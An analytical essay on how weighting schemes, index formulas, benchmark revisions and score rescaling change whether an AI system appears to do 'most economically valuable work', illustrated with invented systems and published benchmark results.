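In price indices, the gaps between weightings are usually tiny compared with P's 6.8 points. Martin (2022), in *Democratic Aggregation*, calculated that weighting households equally would have raised measured US inflation by an average of 0.08 points a year between late 2002 and mid-2021. For another official index, which updates its weights monthly, the figure was 0.19 points, but much of that came from households that happened to buy a car that month. Grouping households into fifths by income or spending reduced the gap to about 0.05 points. Households buy many of the same things, so their inflation rates can't differ very much, whereas P's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9.

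There is no neutral way to choose a weighting. Fisher (2005) argues in *Price Index Aggregation* that the choice depends on value judgments about the distribution of income, and that neither method is satisfactory except in very special circumstances. Edgeworth made the more general point in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of averages as there are purposes" (quoted in Ley).

Martin chooses weights according to the purpose of the measure. Counting each dollar equally may suit a measure of the whole economy, while counting each household equally is attractive for adjusting payments to people's cost of living. Similarly, an investor who wants to know how much payroll AI could replace should use the wage bill, and a government planning to retrain workers should use headcount. OpenAI's charter is about the value of work, so the wage bill or output fits it better than headcount does. But a company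 that says its AI can do "most people's jobs" is making a claim about people. P could narrowly support the charter's claim without supporting the company's.

Price statisticians also have a practical reason to weight households by spending. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) notes that the data for a democratic index, which weights every household equally, would be much harder to collect. AI developers don't have this problem when choosing between headcount and pay, because official US statistics include both for the same occupations.

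### What wages leave out

Unpaid work, such as housework, volunteering and looking after one's own children or parents, has no wage, so a wage-bill index gives it no weight. Suppose 25 people in the invented economy care for relatives full time without pay, and P scores 0.3 on that work, as it does on paid care. Counting their work at a paid carer's $30,000 a year would lower P's wage-bill index from 51.3% to 47.7%. With eight unpaid carers instead of 25, the index would fall to exactly 50%.

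The $30,000 values the childcare at what it would cost to hire someone. It could instead be valued at what the carer could have earned elsewhere, which for a lawyer in this economy is $120,000. The same afternoon with the same child would then count four times as much. Weighting by headcount or hours avoids the pricing problem, but only if the builder counts unpaid workers, whom employment statistics leave out.

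Pay reflects scarcity and bargaining power as well as usefulness. A licensing rule that limits the number of lawyers raises their pay without improving the contracts they write. If a strike won workers in trades and transport a 15% raise, P's index would fall to 49.8%, and P would fail because of those workers' bargaining power.

A wage also pays for an hour of the whole job, not for each task in it. A nurse earns the same for an hour of paperwork as for an hour with a patient in danger, so a wage-bill index gives both hours the same value. A hospital that could hand over only the paperwork might save much less than a nurse's wage for each hour, if a clerk could have done the paperwork for less. *The Iceberg Index* acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that weighting by wage value hides differences within an occupation, where AI may be able to do some tasks but not others, and smooths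 over qualities such as job security and autonomy.

Wages are still of some use despite these objections, because any other way of pricing work would require someone to decide what an hour of nursing is worth, and people would disagree about that at least as much as they do about weights. But the objections do mean that if an AI only narrowly passes when jobs are weighted by total wages, the result is weak evidence that it is generally capable.

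### Wage value in the Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* matches more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 US occupations, then adds up the wage value of the skills the tools can perform. The total is 11.7% of wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. Technology occupations, where people already use AI most visibly, account for 2.2%, or about $211 billion.

Counting dollars instead of workers changes the technology figure, which covers 1.9 million of 151 million workers and so could be at most 1.3% by headcount. The study also estimates that AI can technically perform about 16% of classified labor tasks. If that estimate covers the same work as the 11.7% figure, the tasks AI can do are worth less than the average task.

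None of these figures is close to "most", but they measure something narrower than the charter's definition. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can perform it with some tool, even if the result would not beat a professional's. The index also treats a skill that AI has shown in one occupation as transferable to others, which probably makes the total too high. But it leaves out robots and covers tools on sale in 2025 rather than the best models of late 2026. The 11.7% is better read as a measure of what a particular set of products can do than as a limit on AI's capability.

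### Counting pay only once

*Joules-to-GDP*, from October 2026, tested AI systems on the 220 published GDPval tasks. It values each successful result at the hours an expert needed for the task multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation, and each failed result at zero.

Weighting such values by wages would count pay twice. If two occupations employ equal numbers of workers at $20 and $60 an hour, a ten-hour task is worth $200 in the first and $600 in the second, a ratio of 3 to 1. Wage-bill weights would be 25% and 75%, so the tasks would contribute $50 and $450 to the average, a ratio of 9 to 1. The study therefore weights occupations by sector output and employment instead.

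This avoids the obvious double count, but pay still affects the weights. A sector's output includes the wages it pays, so a sector with high pay tends to have more output per worker, and more weight.

Spreading a whole sector's output over the few occupations tested also produces odd weights. Five media occupations, with 380,000 workers, get the information sector's entire weight of 7.1%, even though the sector includes telecommunications and software publishing. Three healthcare occupations, with 3.9 million workers, get 6.1%. Each journalist or film editor therefore counts about 12 times as much as each healthcare worker. These weights may be acceptable for the study's purpose of comparing the energy efficiency of AI systems, but they are a poor basis for saying what share of the economy's work AI can do.

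AI seems best at different kinds of work depending on whether the measure is success rate or dollar value. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 equaled or beat the expert on 96% of work in personal care and service (here, concierges and recreation workers) and on 69% in architecture and engineering. But its average net value per task was $54 in personal care and $205 in engineering.

### Reweighting one model's results

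The same study makes it possible to try several weights on a real system. It reports GLM 5.2's success rates for 13 categories of occupation, together with the number of workers in each. Adding the pay totals from Patwardhan and colleagues gives these results:

| Weight | GLM 5.2's index |
|---|---|
| Headcount | 55.7% |
| Equal per occupation | 57.5% |
| Sector output, divided by employment | 58.0% |
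| Wage bill | 60.1% |

GLM 5.2 passes a 50% threshold with every weight. With a threshold of 60%, it passes only on the wage bill.

GLM 5.2 scores 4.4 points higher when jobs are weighted by wage bill instead of headcount because, like P, it does better at well-paid work. Two job categories account for 4.0 of those points. GLM 5.2 succeeds on 79% of management tasks, and managers are 23% of these workers but receive 33% of the pay. It succeeds on 38% of office and administrative tasks, and the people in those jobs are 20% of the workers but receive 10% of the pay.

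These figures use averages for whole categories, so they miss differences in pay within each one. Ley found that broad groupings of goods understate the gap between plutocratic and democratic price indices, and the same is probably true here.

The 60.1% is also less certain than it looks, because GDPval has only five published tasks per occupation. General and operations managers receive 16% of the pay, so in a wage-bill index built occupation by occupation, each of their five tasks would carry 3.2% of the total. Losing one comparison would put GLM 5.2 below 60%. If every task is about equally noisy, the wage-bill index has as much random error as an equal-weight index of 16 occupations, even though it covers 44. The grader, another AI model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, adds more uncertainty, because its verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 results.

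Changing the human standard affects the index much more than changing the weights. When the experts could use AI, GLM 5.2 equaled or beat them only about half as often. Its index would then be about 29%, a clear fail. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify whether those humans can use AI.

"Outperform" also seems to rule out ties, which the GLM 5.2 figures count as successes. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval in 2025 as the share of times the AI did better than an expert, but Patwardhan and colleagues include ties in that figure. The public leaderboard used by Epoch AI reports both wins alone and wins plus ties.

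Claude Opus 4.1's score was close enough to 50% for the job weights to matter. If switching from equal to wage-bill weights had added 2.6 points, as it does for GLM 5.2, the model would have reached 50.2%. It is hard to say whether that would have happened, because the sectors where the best models came closest to experts (government, retail and wholesale trade) together have 32% of the weight under both schemes. The ranking depended much less on the weights. Claude Opus 4.1 led in eight of the nine sectors, so only weights that strongly favored the ninth could have put another model first.

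### Newer models and the rest of the economy

More recent models score well above 50% on these tasks. Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, lists scores on the open GDPval tasks from 78.6% for Fable 5 to 86.0% for Grok 4.6. Even if Grok 4.6's failures were all in the occupations with the largest wage bills, so that it failed every task in the top six (which include nursing, software development and law) and some in the seventh, its wage-bill index would still be 50.5%. Switching from equal to wage-bill weights can therefore no longer bring that model's score below 50% on these tasks.

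The choice of jobs matters more than how they are weighted. On Mercor's extended version of the benchmark, the five listed models score between 57.8% and 65.3%, and Fable 5 moves from last place to first.

Of headcount, pay and sector output, only sector output makes GDPval seem to cover most of the economy. Its 44 occupations employ about 30 million people, or 20% of US workers, and their $3 trillion in pay is 32% of all wages, using the totals in *The Iceberg Index*. The nine sectors they belong to produce 76% of GDP, but that figure includes the output of everyone in those sectors, while GDPval covers only a few desk jobs in each. If a system scored perfectly on GDPval, the company that built it could truthfully report that it had mastered leading occupations in sectors that produce three quarters of the economy's output, and a reader could easily take that to mean three quarters of the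 work.

A wider set of occupations would help. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write test questions for every occupation in O\*NET's full classification. They estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. Across 43 occupations that appear in both benchmarks, the average correlation between their rankings of models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In most cases, the new questions predicted GDPval results at least as well as general capability benchmarks did.

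That is useful evidence that cheap tests can stand in for expensive ones when the aim is to compare models. It is weaker evidence about the occupations GDPval leaves out, because there was nothing to check those results against. The tests also use chatbot questions, so they can't show whether a system could repair a roof or calm a frightened patient. The scores compare each model with an older model, o3-mini, rather than with a person, so weighting them by headcount or pay wouldn't show whether a system outperforms humans.

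Wan and colleagues also estimate how much time AI could save, by having a language model play the worker and go through each task step by step. They found that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. A more common method, in which a model rates each task against a list of AI capabilities, gave 68.7%. So when all occupations are weighted equally, whether most of them meet this threshold depends on the estimation method.

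The share of workers in those occupations could be well above or below 46.6%. The method produces a separate estimate for each occupation, so that share could be calculated by combining the estimates with employment data.

A single overall rating can't be reweighted in this way. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models by Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. The scores are so close that a different mix of jobs could easily change the order. A buyer who cares mostly about nursing or accounting would need the results for those occupations to choose a model.

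## Keeping the weights comparable as AI changes wages and employment

Employment and pay figures describe an economy in a particular year. If AI later changes what work people do and what they earn, whoever builds the index can keep the old weights or adopt new ones, and that choice can change whether a system that has only improved counts as generally capable.

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the computer scientist Togelius (2024) objects to definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter, which depends on "most economically valuable work". Togelius argues that when machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable, and most people stop doing it and find other paid work. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined an economy with few farmers and many management consultants, rheumatologists and software developers. If the same thing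 keeps happening, the work that counts as most economically valuable will change whenever machines come close to doing it better than people.

What counts as generally capable also changes if we go back in time. Togelius imagines taking a language model to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice about farming, but it couldn't milk a cow or harvest wheat, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers. So the same model would score low with medieval weights and much higher with today's.

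This history is good evidence that a claim about "most work" needs a date. Togelius also claims, more strongly, that it is preposterous to expect any technology to beat people at the new work they invent in response to it. The evidence for that is weaker, because past machines each did a narrow range of things. A tractor, for example, couldn't do the bookkeeping jobs that farm workers might move into. A capability index is supposed to measure, among other things, whether an AI could do such new jobs too.

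### Weights from before or after the economy adjusts

*ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same history and keeps the definition. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now. It would still be odd to say that farm machines can do most economically valuable work, because farming is now such a small part of the economy. ParrotRobot therefore takes the weights from the economy after it has adjusted to AI. An AI meets the definition if it could still do more than half of the valuable work in that adjusted economy. Income from AI would then exceed half of GDP, and labor income would be far below half.

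Another commenter, robo, prefers to use the economy's values from before it adjusts. Suppose someone in 1800 could call 2025 and ask how much of the economy depends on mechanized farming. The caller learns that it is a tiny share, gets the same answer about top hats, and concludes that neither will matter much to humanity.

If farm work was 60% of all work in 1800 and is 1% now (both numbers are invented), a machine that can do all of it and nothing else has an index of 60% with the 1800 weights and 1% with today's. The first figure is the share of work familiar to someone in 1800 that was about to change, and the second is the share of today's work that the machine can do. Only the 1800 weights distinguish farm machinery from top hats, which were never a large part of the economy.

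Robo worries about the case where an AI does remote work almost for free while human manual labor remains valuable. ParrotRobot replies that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, because AI still couldn't do most of what they did all day. And if software gradually took over half of today's tasks across 50 years, the change would feel like ordinary economic growth.

Old weights are better for estimating how large a change is coming, and new weights are better for finding out what people are still needed for. But nobody can collect the weights for ParrotRobot's version until the economy has adjusted, so a developer can't use them when it launches a model.

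### If wages stop following output

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes what an economy might look like after it has adjusted to AGI. The model defines AGI as computers being able to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computation, and assumes that the supply of computation grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand if output is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of human workers would limit growth. People may keep some supplementary work, because the computation needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

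If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the total supply of computation, C is the computation it would take to replace the whole workforce, and A is the output from one unit of computation. Workers earn the value of the computation they save, A × C, so labor's share of output is C ÷ (Q + C). If C is 100, labor gets half of all income when Q is 100, 10% when Q is 900 and 1% when Q is 9,900. Total wages are the same in all three cases.

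Labor's share therefore goes to zero, even when people keep some supplementary work. Yet Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce things the old way, so employers in a competitive economy have to pay them at least what they would earn that way. The proof assumes that computation and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the group also needs land or energy and has to outbid the AI economy for it.

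This economy would easily pass ParrotRobot's test, but a wage-bill index would describe it poorly, because the weights would still sum to one while covering a vanishing share of production. Suppose the only work people still do is hospitality and live performance. If scores measure what AI actually does, the index is close to 0%, although AI produces nearly everything. If they measure what AI could do, the index is 100% with any weights, because Restrepo assumes that computers could do every task.

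So even if employers still pay people for some work, AI may be able to do it. This partly answers Togelius, since people could keep finding new paid work without being better at it than machines. But Restrepo assumes that AI will become able to do every task, which Togelius doubts.

Wages can also mislead during the transition. Restrepo considers a case in which computation is plentiful but the knowledge of how to automate each task is still missing. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may then earn large premiums, which vanish when AI learns the last of those tasks. Suppose two occupations have equal numbers of workers and equal pay, and an AI can do all of one and none of the other. Its wage-bill index is 50%. If pay in the second occupation triples, the index drops to 25% even though the AI has not become less capable, and it jumps to 100% when the AI learns that occupation.

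### System P a few years later

The invented economy can change in a similar way. AI takes over much of the desk work, so employers need fewer people for it and pay them less. Workers move into care, teaching, trades and transport, where pay rises, while P gets better at everything.

| Job group | Workers | Average wage ($ thousand) | Share of all wages | Score of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and analysis | 10 → 5 | 72 → 50 | 19.4% → 6.4% | 0.90 → 0.95 |
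| Office | 25 → 10 | 24 → 20 | 16.1% → 5.1% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Care and teaching | 30 → 40 | 30 → 36 | 24.2% → 36.6% | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Trades and transport | 30 → 40 | 30 → 36 | 24.2% → 36.6% | 0.10 → 0.15 |
| Management and law | 5 → 5 | 120 → 120 | 16.1% → 15.3% | 0.70 → 0.75 |

Two sets of scores and two sets of wage-bill weights give four possible values of P's index:

| | Old scores | New scores |
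|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 51.3% | 57.1% |
| New weights | 35.1% | 40.4% |

With base-period weights, which are fixed at the earlier date, P rises from 51.3% to 57.1%, further above a 50% threshold. If the builder switches to current-period weights, P instead falls from 51.3% to 40.4% and fails, even though all of its scores went up.

The fall splits into a part that comes from P and a part that comes from the economy. With w for weights, s for scores, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later dates,

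change in index = Σ w₀ × (s₁ − s₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀) × s₁.

The first sum is the gain in capability at the old weights, +5.8 points, and the second is the effect of reweighting, −16.7 points, for a total of −10.9. If we change the weights first and the scores afterward, reweighting accounts for −16.2 points and capability for +5.3. In either order, changes in the economy moved the index about three times as far as changes in P did.

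Most of the effect of reweighting comes from people changing jobs. If the workers had moved but each group's pay had stayed the same, P's index would be 44.7%, so employment accounts for about 12.4 of the 16.7 points and pay for the remaining 4.3. Weighting by headcount therefore doesn't solve the problem. With the new scores, P's headcount index is 50.8% using the old numbers of workers and 37.5% using the new ones.

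If nobody updates the even system, Q, its scores stay the same, but its wage-bill index still drops from 51.1% to 47.5%, and it fails too.

Whether that is a defect depends on the use. If the claim is that an AI can do most of the work people are now paid for, then it was true of Q and is now correctly judged false. But it would make no sense for a safety limit to work this way, because a company could take a system over the limit, sell it widely enough to displace office workers, and find it under the limit again without any change to what it could do.

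### Index formulas for scores instead of prices

Price statisticians have the same difficulty, because both prices and shopping baskets change. Suppose a household buys 10 kilograms each of beef and chicken at $10 a kilogram. Beef then doubles in price, and the household switches to 5 kilograms of beef and 15 of chicken. The old basket costs $300 instead of $200, a rise of 50%. The new basket costs $250 and would have cost $200 at the old prices, a rise of 25%.

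A *Laspeyres index* measures price change with the old basket, and a *Paasche index* with the new one. The two can differ substantially (Diewert, 2021). The old basket doesn't reflect the switch to chicken, so it overstates inflation, an error economists call *substitution bias*. The new basket understates inflation.

To measure growth in capability, we can put scores where the prices were and weights where the quantities were:

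Laspeyres = Σ w₀s₁ ÷ Σ w₀s₀

Paasche = Σ w₁s₁ ÷ Σ w₁s₀

P's score grew by 11.3% on the Laspeyres index (57.1 ÷ 51.3) and by 15.0% on the Paasche index (40.4 ÷ 35.1, with the growth rate calculated from unrounded inputs). Each index applies a single set of weights to P's old and new scores, so workers moving between jobs can't be mistaken for a change in P.

The *Fisher index*, which the economist Irving Fisher championed in 1922, is the geometric mean of the two:

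Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche).

For P it is √(1.113 × 1.150), or growth of 13.1%. Diewert considers this the best way to average the two indices.

The *Törnqvist index* averages the growth of each score instead. It raises each ratio s₁ ÷ s₀ to the power of that group's average share of the index at the two dates, then multiplies the results. Software supplied 34% of P's old index (0.194 × 0.9 out of 0.513) and supplies 15% of the new one, so its ratio is raised to the power of 0.245. This gives P growth of 13.3%. Mistakenly using each group's share of wages as the power gives 22.2%, because P's small rise from 0.10 to 0.15 in trades and transport then counts as 50% growth in nearly a third of the economy.

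P improved by between 11% and 15% on all four indices. Its growth is therefore fairly robust to the change in the economy, but its level isn't, and whether P passes depends on its level. Averaging the old and new weights gives P 48.7%, a narrow fail that a slightly different average could turn into a pass.

Part of this robustness comes from the example. P gained 10 points in office work and 5 points everywhere else, so its index gains between 5 and 10 points with any fixed weights. If a system gained 40 points in office work and nothing elsewhere, its index would grow by very different amounts with the old and new weights.

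Old weights can overstate or understate AI progress, depending on where AI improves fastest and how the economy changes. If AI improves most at desk work and the economy then moves away from desk work, the old weights overstate progress, as they overstate inflation. For P they understate it, giving 11.3% compared with 15.0% at the new weights. P's largest percentage gains were in trades and care, where its scores had been very low, and the weight moved to those fields. If P had improved only in software, office work and management, the old weights would have overstated its progress, giving 6.6% compared with 4.5% at the new ones. Correcting an AI index for substitution bias therefore requires first checking which scores grew fastest.

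New occupations cause a different problem. A job that didn't exist at the earlier date has no weight in a Laspeyres index, and a Paasche index requires the old system's score on that job. Price statisticians have a similar problem with new products, since they can't find out what a smartphone would have cost in 1980. AI developers can get the missing score by running the old model on the new tasks, if they have kept it.

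### Testing the formulas

Statisticians apply formal tests to index formulas. Under the identity test, the index should equal 1 if every price is the same at both dates, even if people buy different quantities, as the *Introduction* to an International Monetary Fund volume on price indices explains. Monotonicity here means that if every score rises, measured growth must be positive. The time reversal test requires that growth from the first date to the second, multiplied by growth from the second back to the first, equal 1.

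| Measure | P's growth | Identity | Monotonicity | Time reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres, old weights | +11.3% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Paasche, new weights | +15.0% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Fisher | +13.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Törnqvist | +13.3% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Change in the level, each date with its own weights | −21.2% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last row shows the result when a builder updates the weights every year and compares the headline numbers. This measure fails the identity test for Q, whose index fell although its scores stayed the same, and it fails monotonicity for P. It passes time reversal, as any ratio of two levels must, so that test alone cannot rule it out.

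The Laspeyres index fails time reversal because going backward changes which weights count as old. Going forward multiplies P's index by 1.113, and going back, with the later weights, multiplies it by 0.870. The product is 0.968, so P appears to lose 3.2% by returning to where it started. *The Ottawa Group After 30 Years* points out that an ordinary average of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices also fails. For P, though, the product is then 1.0003, an error too small to notice.

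Diewert (2020) concludes that the Fisher index seems to satisfy more reasonable tests than any other formula that compares two dates. The Törnqvist index does about as well here, but geometric formulas need more care when scores can grow several-fold. One example is a geometric version of the Laspeyres index, which takes its exponents from the earlier date only. If a system covers two equally weighted job groups and its scores rise from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.9, measured growth is 25%. If the low score had started at 0.2, the system would have improved less, but measured growth would be 31%.

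*Counter examples*, part of an online course in price index theory, treats this as a pathological case because it can happen only when some price ratio is at least about 2.72 times the index. Consumer prices seldom diverge that much, but AI scores do. For example, the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in eight months.

No formula passes every proposed test. *The axiomatic approach*, from the same course, says that tests can contradict one another and that the choice among them depends on the purpose of the index. The Fisher index fails the circularity test, which requires growth from 2026 to 2027, multiplied by growth from 2027 to 2028, to equal growth from 2026 to 2028.

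That failure matters for anyone who updates weights every year and multiplies the yearly results together, a method called *chaining*. The official US price index for personal consumption is a chained Fisher index. Chaining keeps the weights recent and compares each year with the next on a common basis, but the result depends on what happens between the first and last dates. If P improves first and the economy changes a year later, a chained Fisher index gives 11.3%, because all the improvement happened under the old weights. If the economy changes first, it gives 15.0%. A direct comparison of the two dates gives 13.1% in both cases.

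The errors can also build up, which statisticians call *chain drift*. If scores and weights went back and forth between P's two states ten times, a chained Laspeyres index would end 27% below its starting point, even though both had returned to their original values. A single model's scores don't normally go back and forth, but those of the best available system can. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 60 points while it was unavailable, which left Claude Opus 4.8 as the best available model with 56.

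### When the tests change

The Intelligence Index averages scores on a changing set of benchmarks, so its basket consists of tests rather than jobs. In 1823 the economist Joseph Lowe suggested updating the basket of a price index every five years. The Intelligence Index has had nine versions in 2026 alone, according to the version history published by Artificial Analysis.

| Version | In use from (2026) | Leading model | Its score |
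|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | (until January) | | 73 |
| 4.0 | January | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| 4.1 | June | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 4.3 | September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 5.0 | October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

If the table were read as one series, the best AI of October 2026 would appear to be 15 points worse than the best AI of the previous year. The Decoder reported that the drop from 73 to 50 happened when Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests with harder ones. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 points in August to 51 in September for the same reason.

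There are good reasons for such revisions. A test no longer distinguishes between the strongest models once they all score near the maximum, and developers can train for a test whose questions are public. But replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's index score even if its abilities haven't changed. GPQA, a set of science questions, had a weight of 6% in the June version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a model that answers 95% of them correctly gets 5.7 index points. If the same weight went to GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 26.2% on it, would get 1.6 points.

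Models' scores don't all fall by the same proportion when an index is revised, so the gaps and rankings can change along with the scale. When GPT-6 Astra launched in early September, Artificial Analysis found that it had "similar performance" to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Version 4.2 of the index, introduced on September 4, put Astra 4 points ahead of Sol and second to Claude Fable 5.1. By September 9, version 4.3 put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

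Much of this comes from the choice of tests and their weights. Version 4.2 halved the weight of GDPval-AA, a test based on OpenAI's GDPval tasks, from 20% to 10%. Astra scores about 45 rating points below Sol on that test. The same revision added two tests on which Astra does better than Sol. On GDP.pdf, Astra's 5-point lead at a 10% weight adds half an index point. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, its lead of about 85 rating points adds roughly 0.6 index points at Artificial Analysis's current conversion rate.

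Version 4.3 then replaced two more tests. Astra leads Sol by 19.2 points on the new command-line test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight, and by about 9 points on the new business-workflow test, AutomationBench-AA, which has a 5% weight. Those two leads account for about 2.3 points of Astra's 6-point margin. Artificial Analysis also improved its grading at around the same time, so the choice of tests may not explain everything.

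Artificial Analysis had been preparing the changes for months and said it had held some back to keep the index stable during major launches. Still, within a week, a reader could have learned both that Astra was about as good as its predecessor and that it tied for the best model in the world.

Some revisions barely change the results. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, the largest change was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. Readers can see how much a revision changed the results if the builder publishes old and new scores side by side.

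### Linking old and new versions

Price statisticians join two baskets by pricing both in the same period and using the ratio to rescale one series. The equivalent for AI is to test some model on both versions of an index:

linked score = new score × (link model's old score ÷ link model's new score).

Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and, as Artificial Analysis reports, 51 on version 4.3, a ratio of 1.235. Multiplying Astra's 53 on the new version by that ratio gives 65.5 on the old scale. If the link between versions is instead Claude Fable 5, which went from 60 in June to 50 in September, the ratio is 1.2 and Astra gets 63.6. The choice of link model changes Astra's converted score by about two points, which is more than the gap between first and second place in version 5.0.

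Linking also can't recover the scores models would have received on the old version. With Opus 5 as the link, Sol's 47 becomes 58.1, more than 7 points below Astra's linked score, although the index at Astra's launch had the two models performing about the same. Linking multiplies every model's new score by the same ratio, so the new version's ranking stays the same on the old scale. The linked series is reasonable for charting the field's progress but unreliable for judging whether one model would have passed an old threshold.

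Testing many models on both versions would help, and this is easier than in price statistics because old models can take new tests. But the overlap is often small. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of 110 model designs with their Intelligence Index scores. In early November, 87 of them had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total on version 5.0. Raschka doesn't link the versions and shows their scores on separate cards, because a difference between the scores may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

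The revision to version 5.0, announced by Artificial Analysis (2026), also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download or soon will be able to, from 3 points to 12. Whether open models appear to have nearly caught up therefore depends on which version is cited. The new version also dropped GDPval-AA, the test closest to the charter's "economically valuable work", which had carried the largest weight in the index four months earlier.

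Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Building such a scale requires fitting many benchmarks together statistically, which makes the weights depend on the data. Keeping the index separate from the current ranking is sensible because tracking progress requires stable tests, while a good ranking has to be updated with new ones.

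A threshold depends on the version of the index as much as on the score. If laboratories had agreed in August to treat 60 points as a limit, Claude Opus 5 would have been over it that month and 9 points under it in September. They could avoid this by specifying the version in the agreement and continuing to run it after the publisher replaces it. That works only for limits well below the top of the old scale, because once the best models have nearly mastered a version's tests, it can't measure how much better a new model is.

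## Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose model A answers 90% of a set of science questions correctly and has a rating of 1,500 from head-to-head comparisons of office work. Model B answers 30% of the questions correctly and has a rating of 1,510. If the index's builder writes the accuracies as 0.90 and 0.30 and averages each model's two numbers, B wins 755 to 750. If the builder writes them as 90 and 30, A wins 795 to 770. The winner changes with the choice of decimals or percentages, even though the two tests have equal weight both times.

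Times and error rates add another difficulty because lower values are better. A builder can convert an error rate into a score where higher is better by subtracting it from 1 or by dividing 1 by it. If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the first method raises its score from 0.98 to 0.99, and the second doubles it from 50 to 100.

### Rescaling changes the weights

Most methods for putting results on a common scale subtract a starting point *a* from the raw result *x* and divide by a length *b*:

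rescaled score = (x − a) ÷ b

If the test has weight *w*, one more raw point adds *w* ÷ *b* to the index. The builder publishes *w*, but the choice of *b* matters just as much.

| Method | Starting point a | Length b |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Zero, or the result of random play | Human result minus a |
| Floor and ceiling | Lowest result on the scale | Highest minus lowest |
| Standardizing | Average across models | Standard deviation across models |

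The Intelligence Index includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index rescales a model's rating on this test by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so ratings of 500 or below score 0 and ratings of 2,500 or above score 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so 100 rating points between those limits are worth 0.75 index points. If the company lowered the upper limit to 1,500, they would be worth 1.5, even though the published weight stayed at 15%. Artificial Analysis says it may change these limits as models improve.

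A floor is also useful for multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so a builder might count 25% as zero. A model that answers 60% correctly then scores 47%, and each raw point above the floor counts a third more.

Standardizing scores divides each benchmark's weight by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one benchmark and 2 points on another. Model A scores 80 and 96, and model B scores 70 and 98. A has the higher plain average, 88 to 84. After standardizing, A leads by half a standard deviation on the first benchmark and trails by a full standard deviation on the second, so B has the higher average.

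The case for standardizing is that a benchmark on which all models score about the same has little effect on how a plain average ranks them, whatever its official weight. But a small spread may be mostly luck. If the second benchmark has 100 questions and models get about 97% of them right, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Standardizing would then give each of those nearly random points ten times the weight of a point on the first benchmark.

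A builder can also set the floor and ceiling at the worst and best results among the systems being compared. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari video games for testing AI, points out that the best system then gets 1 even if it is terrible by human standards, and that with only two systems, the better one always gets 1 and the other 0.

For P and Q, this reduces the index to the share of workers in the job groups where each system is ahead, which is 40% for P and 60% for Q. If a third system, R, equals Q at desk work and scores 1.0 in care and teaching and in trades and transport, Q's lead over P in those two groups is then small relative to R's. Q's index drops from 60% to 19% while P's stays at 40%, so P now ranks above Q even though neither system has changed.

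Ranking the systems in each group and averaging the ranks has a similar weakness. Q beats P before R is added and ties with P afterward. Ranks also ignore margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Dividing by a human baseline avoids dependence on the other systems being compared, but the builder has to choose which humans set the baseline.

### Whose performance counts as 1

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that definitions of AGI based on beating humans often don't specify which humans, so their apparent success depends on quietly choosing a favorable comparison group. Researchers who do specify one choose very different people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. GDPval uses experienced professionals.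 *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and takes the best human attempt at each task.

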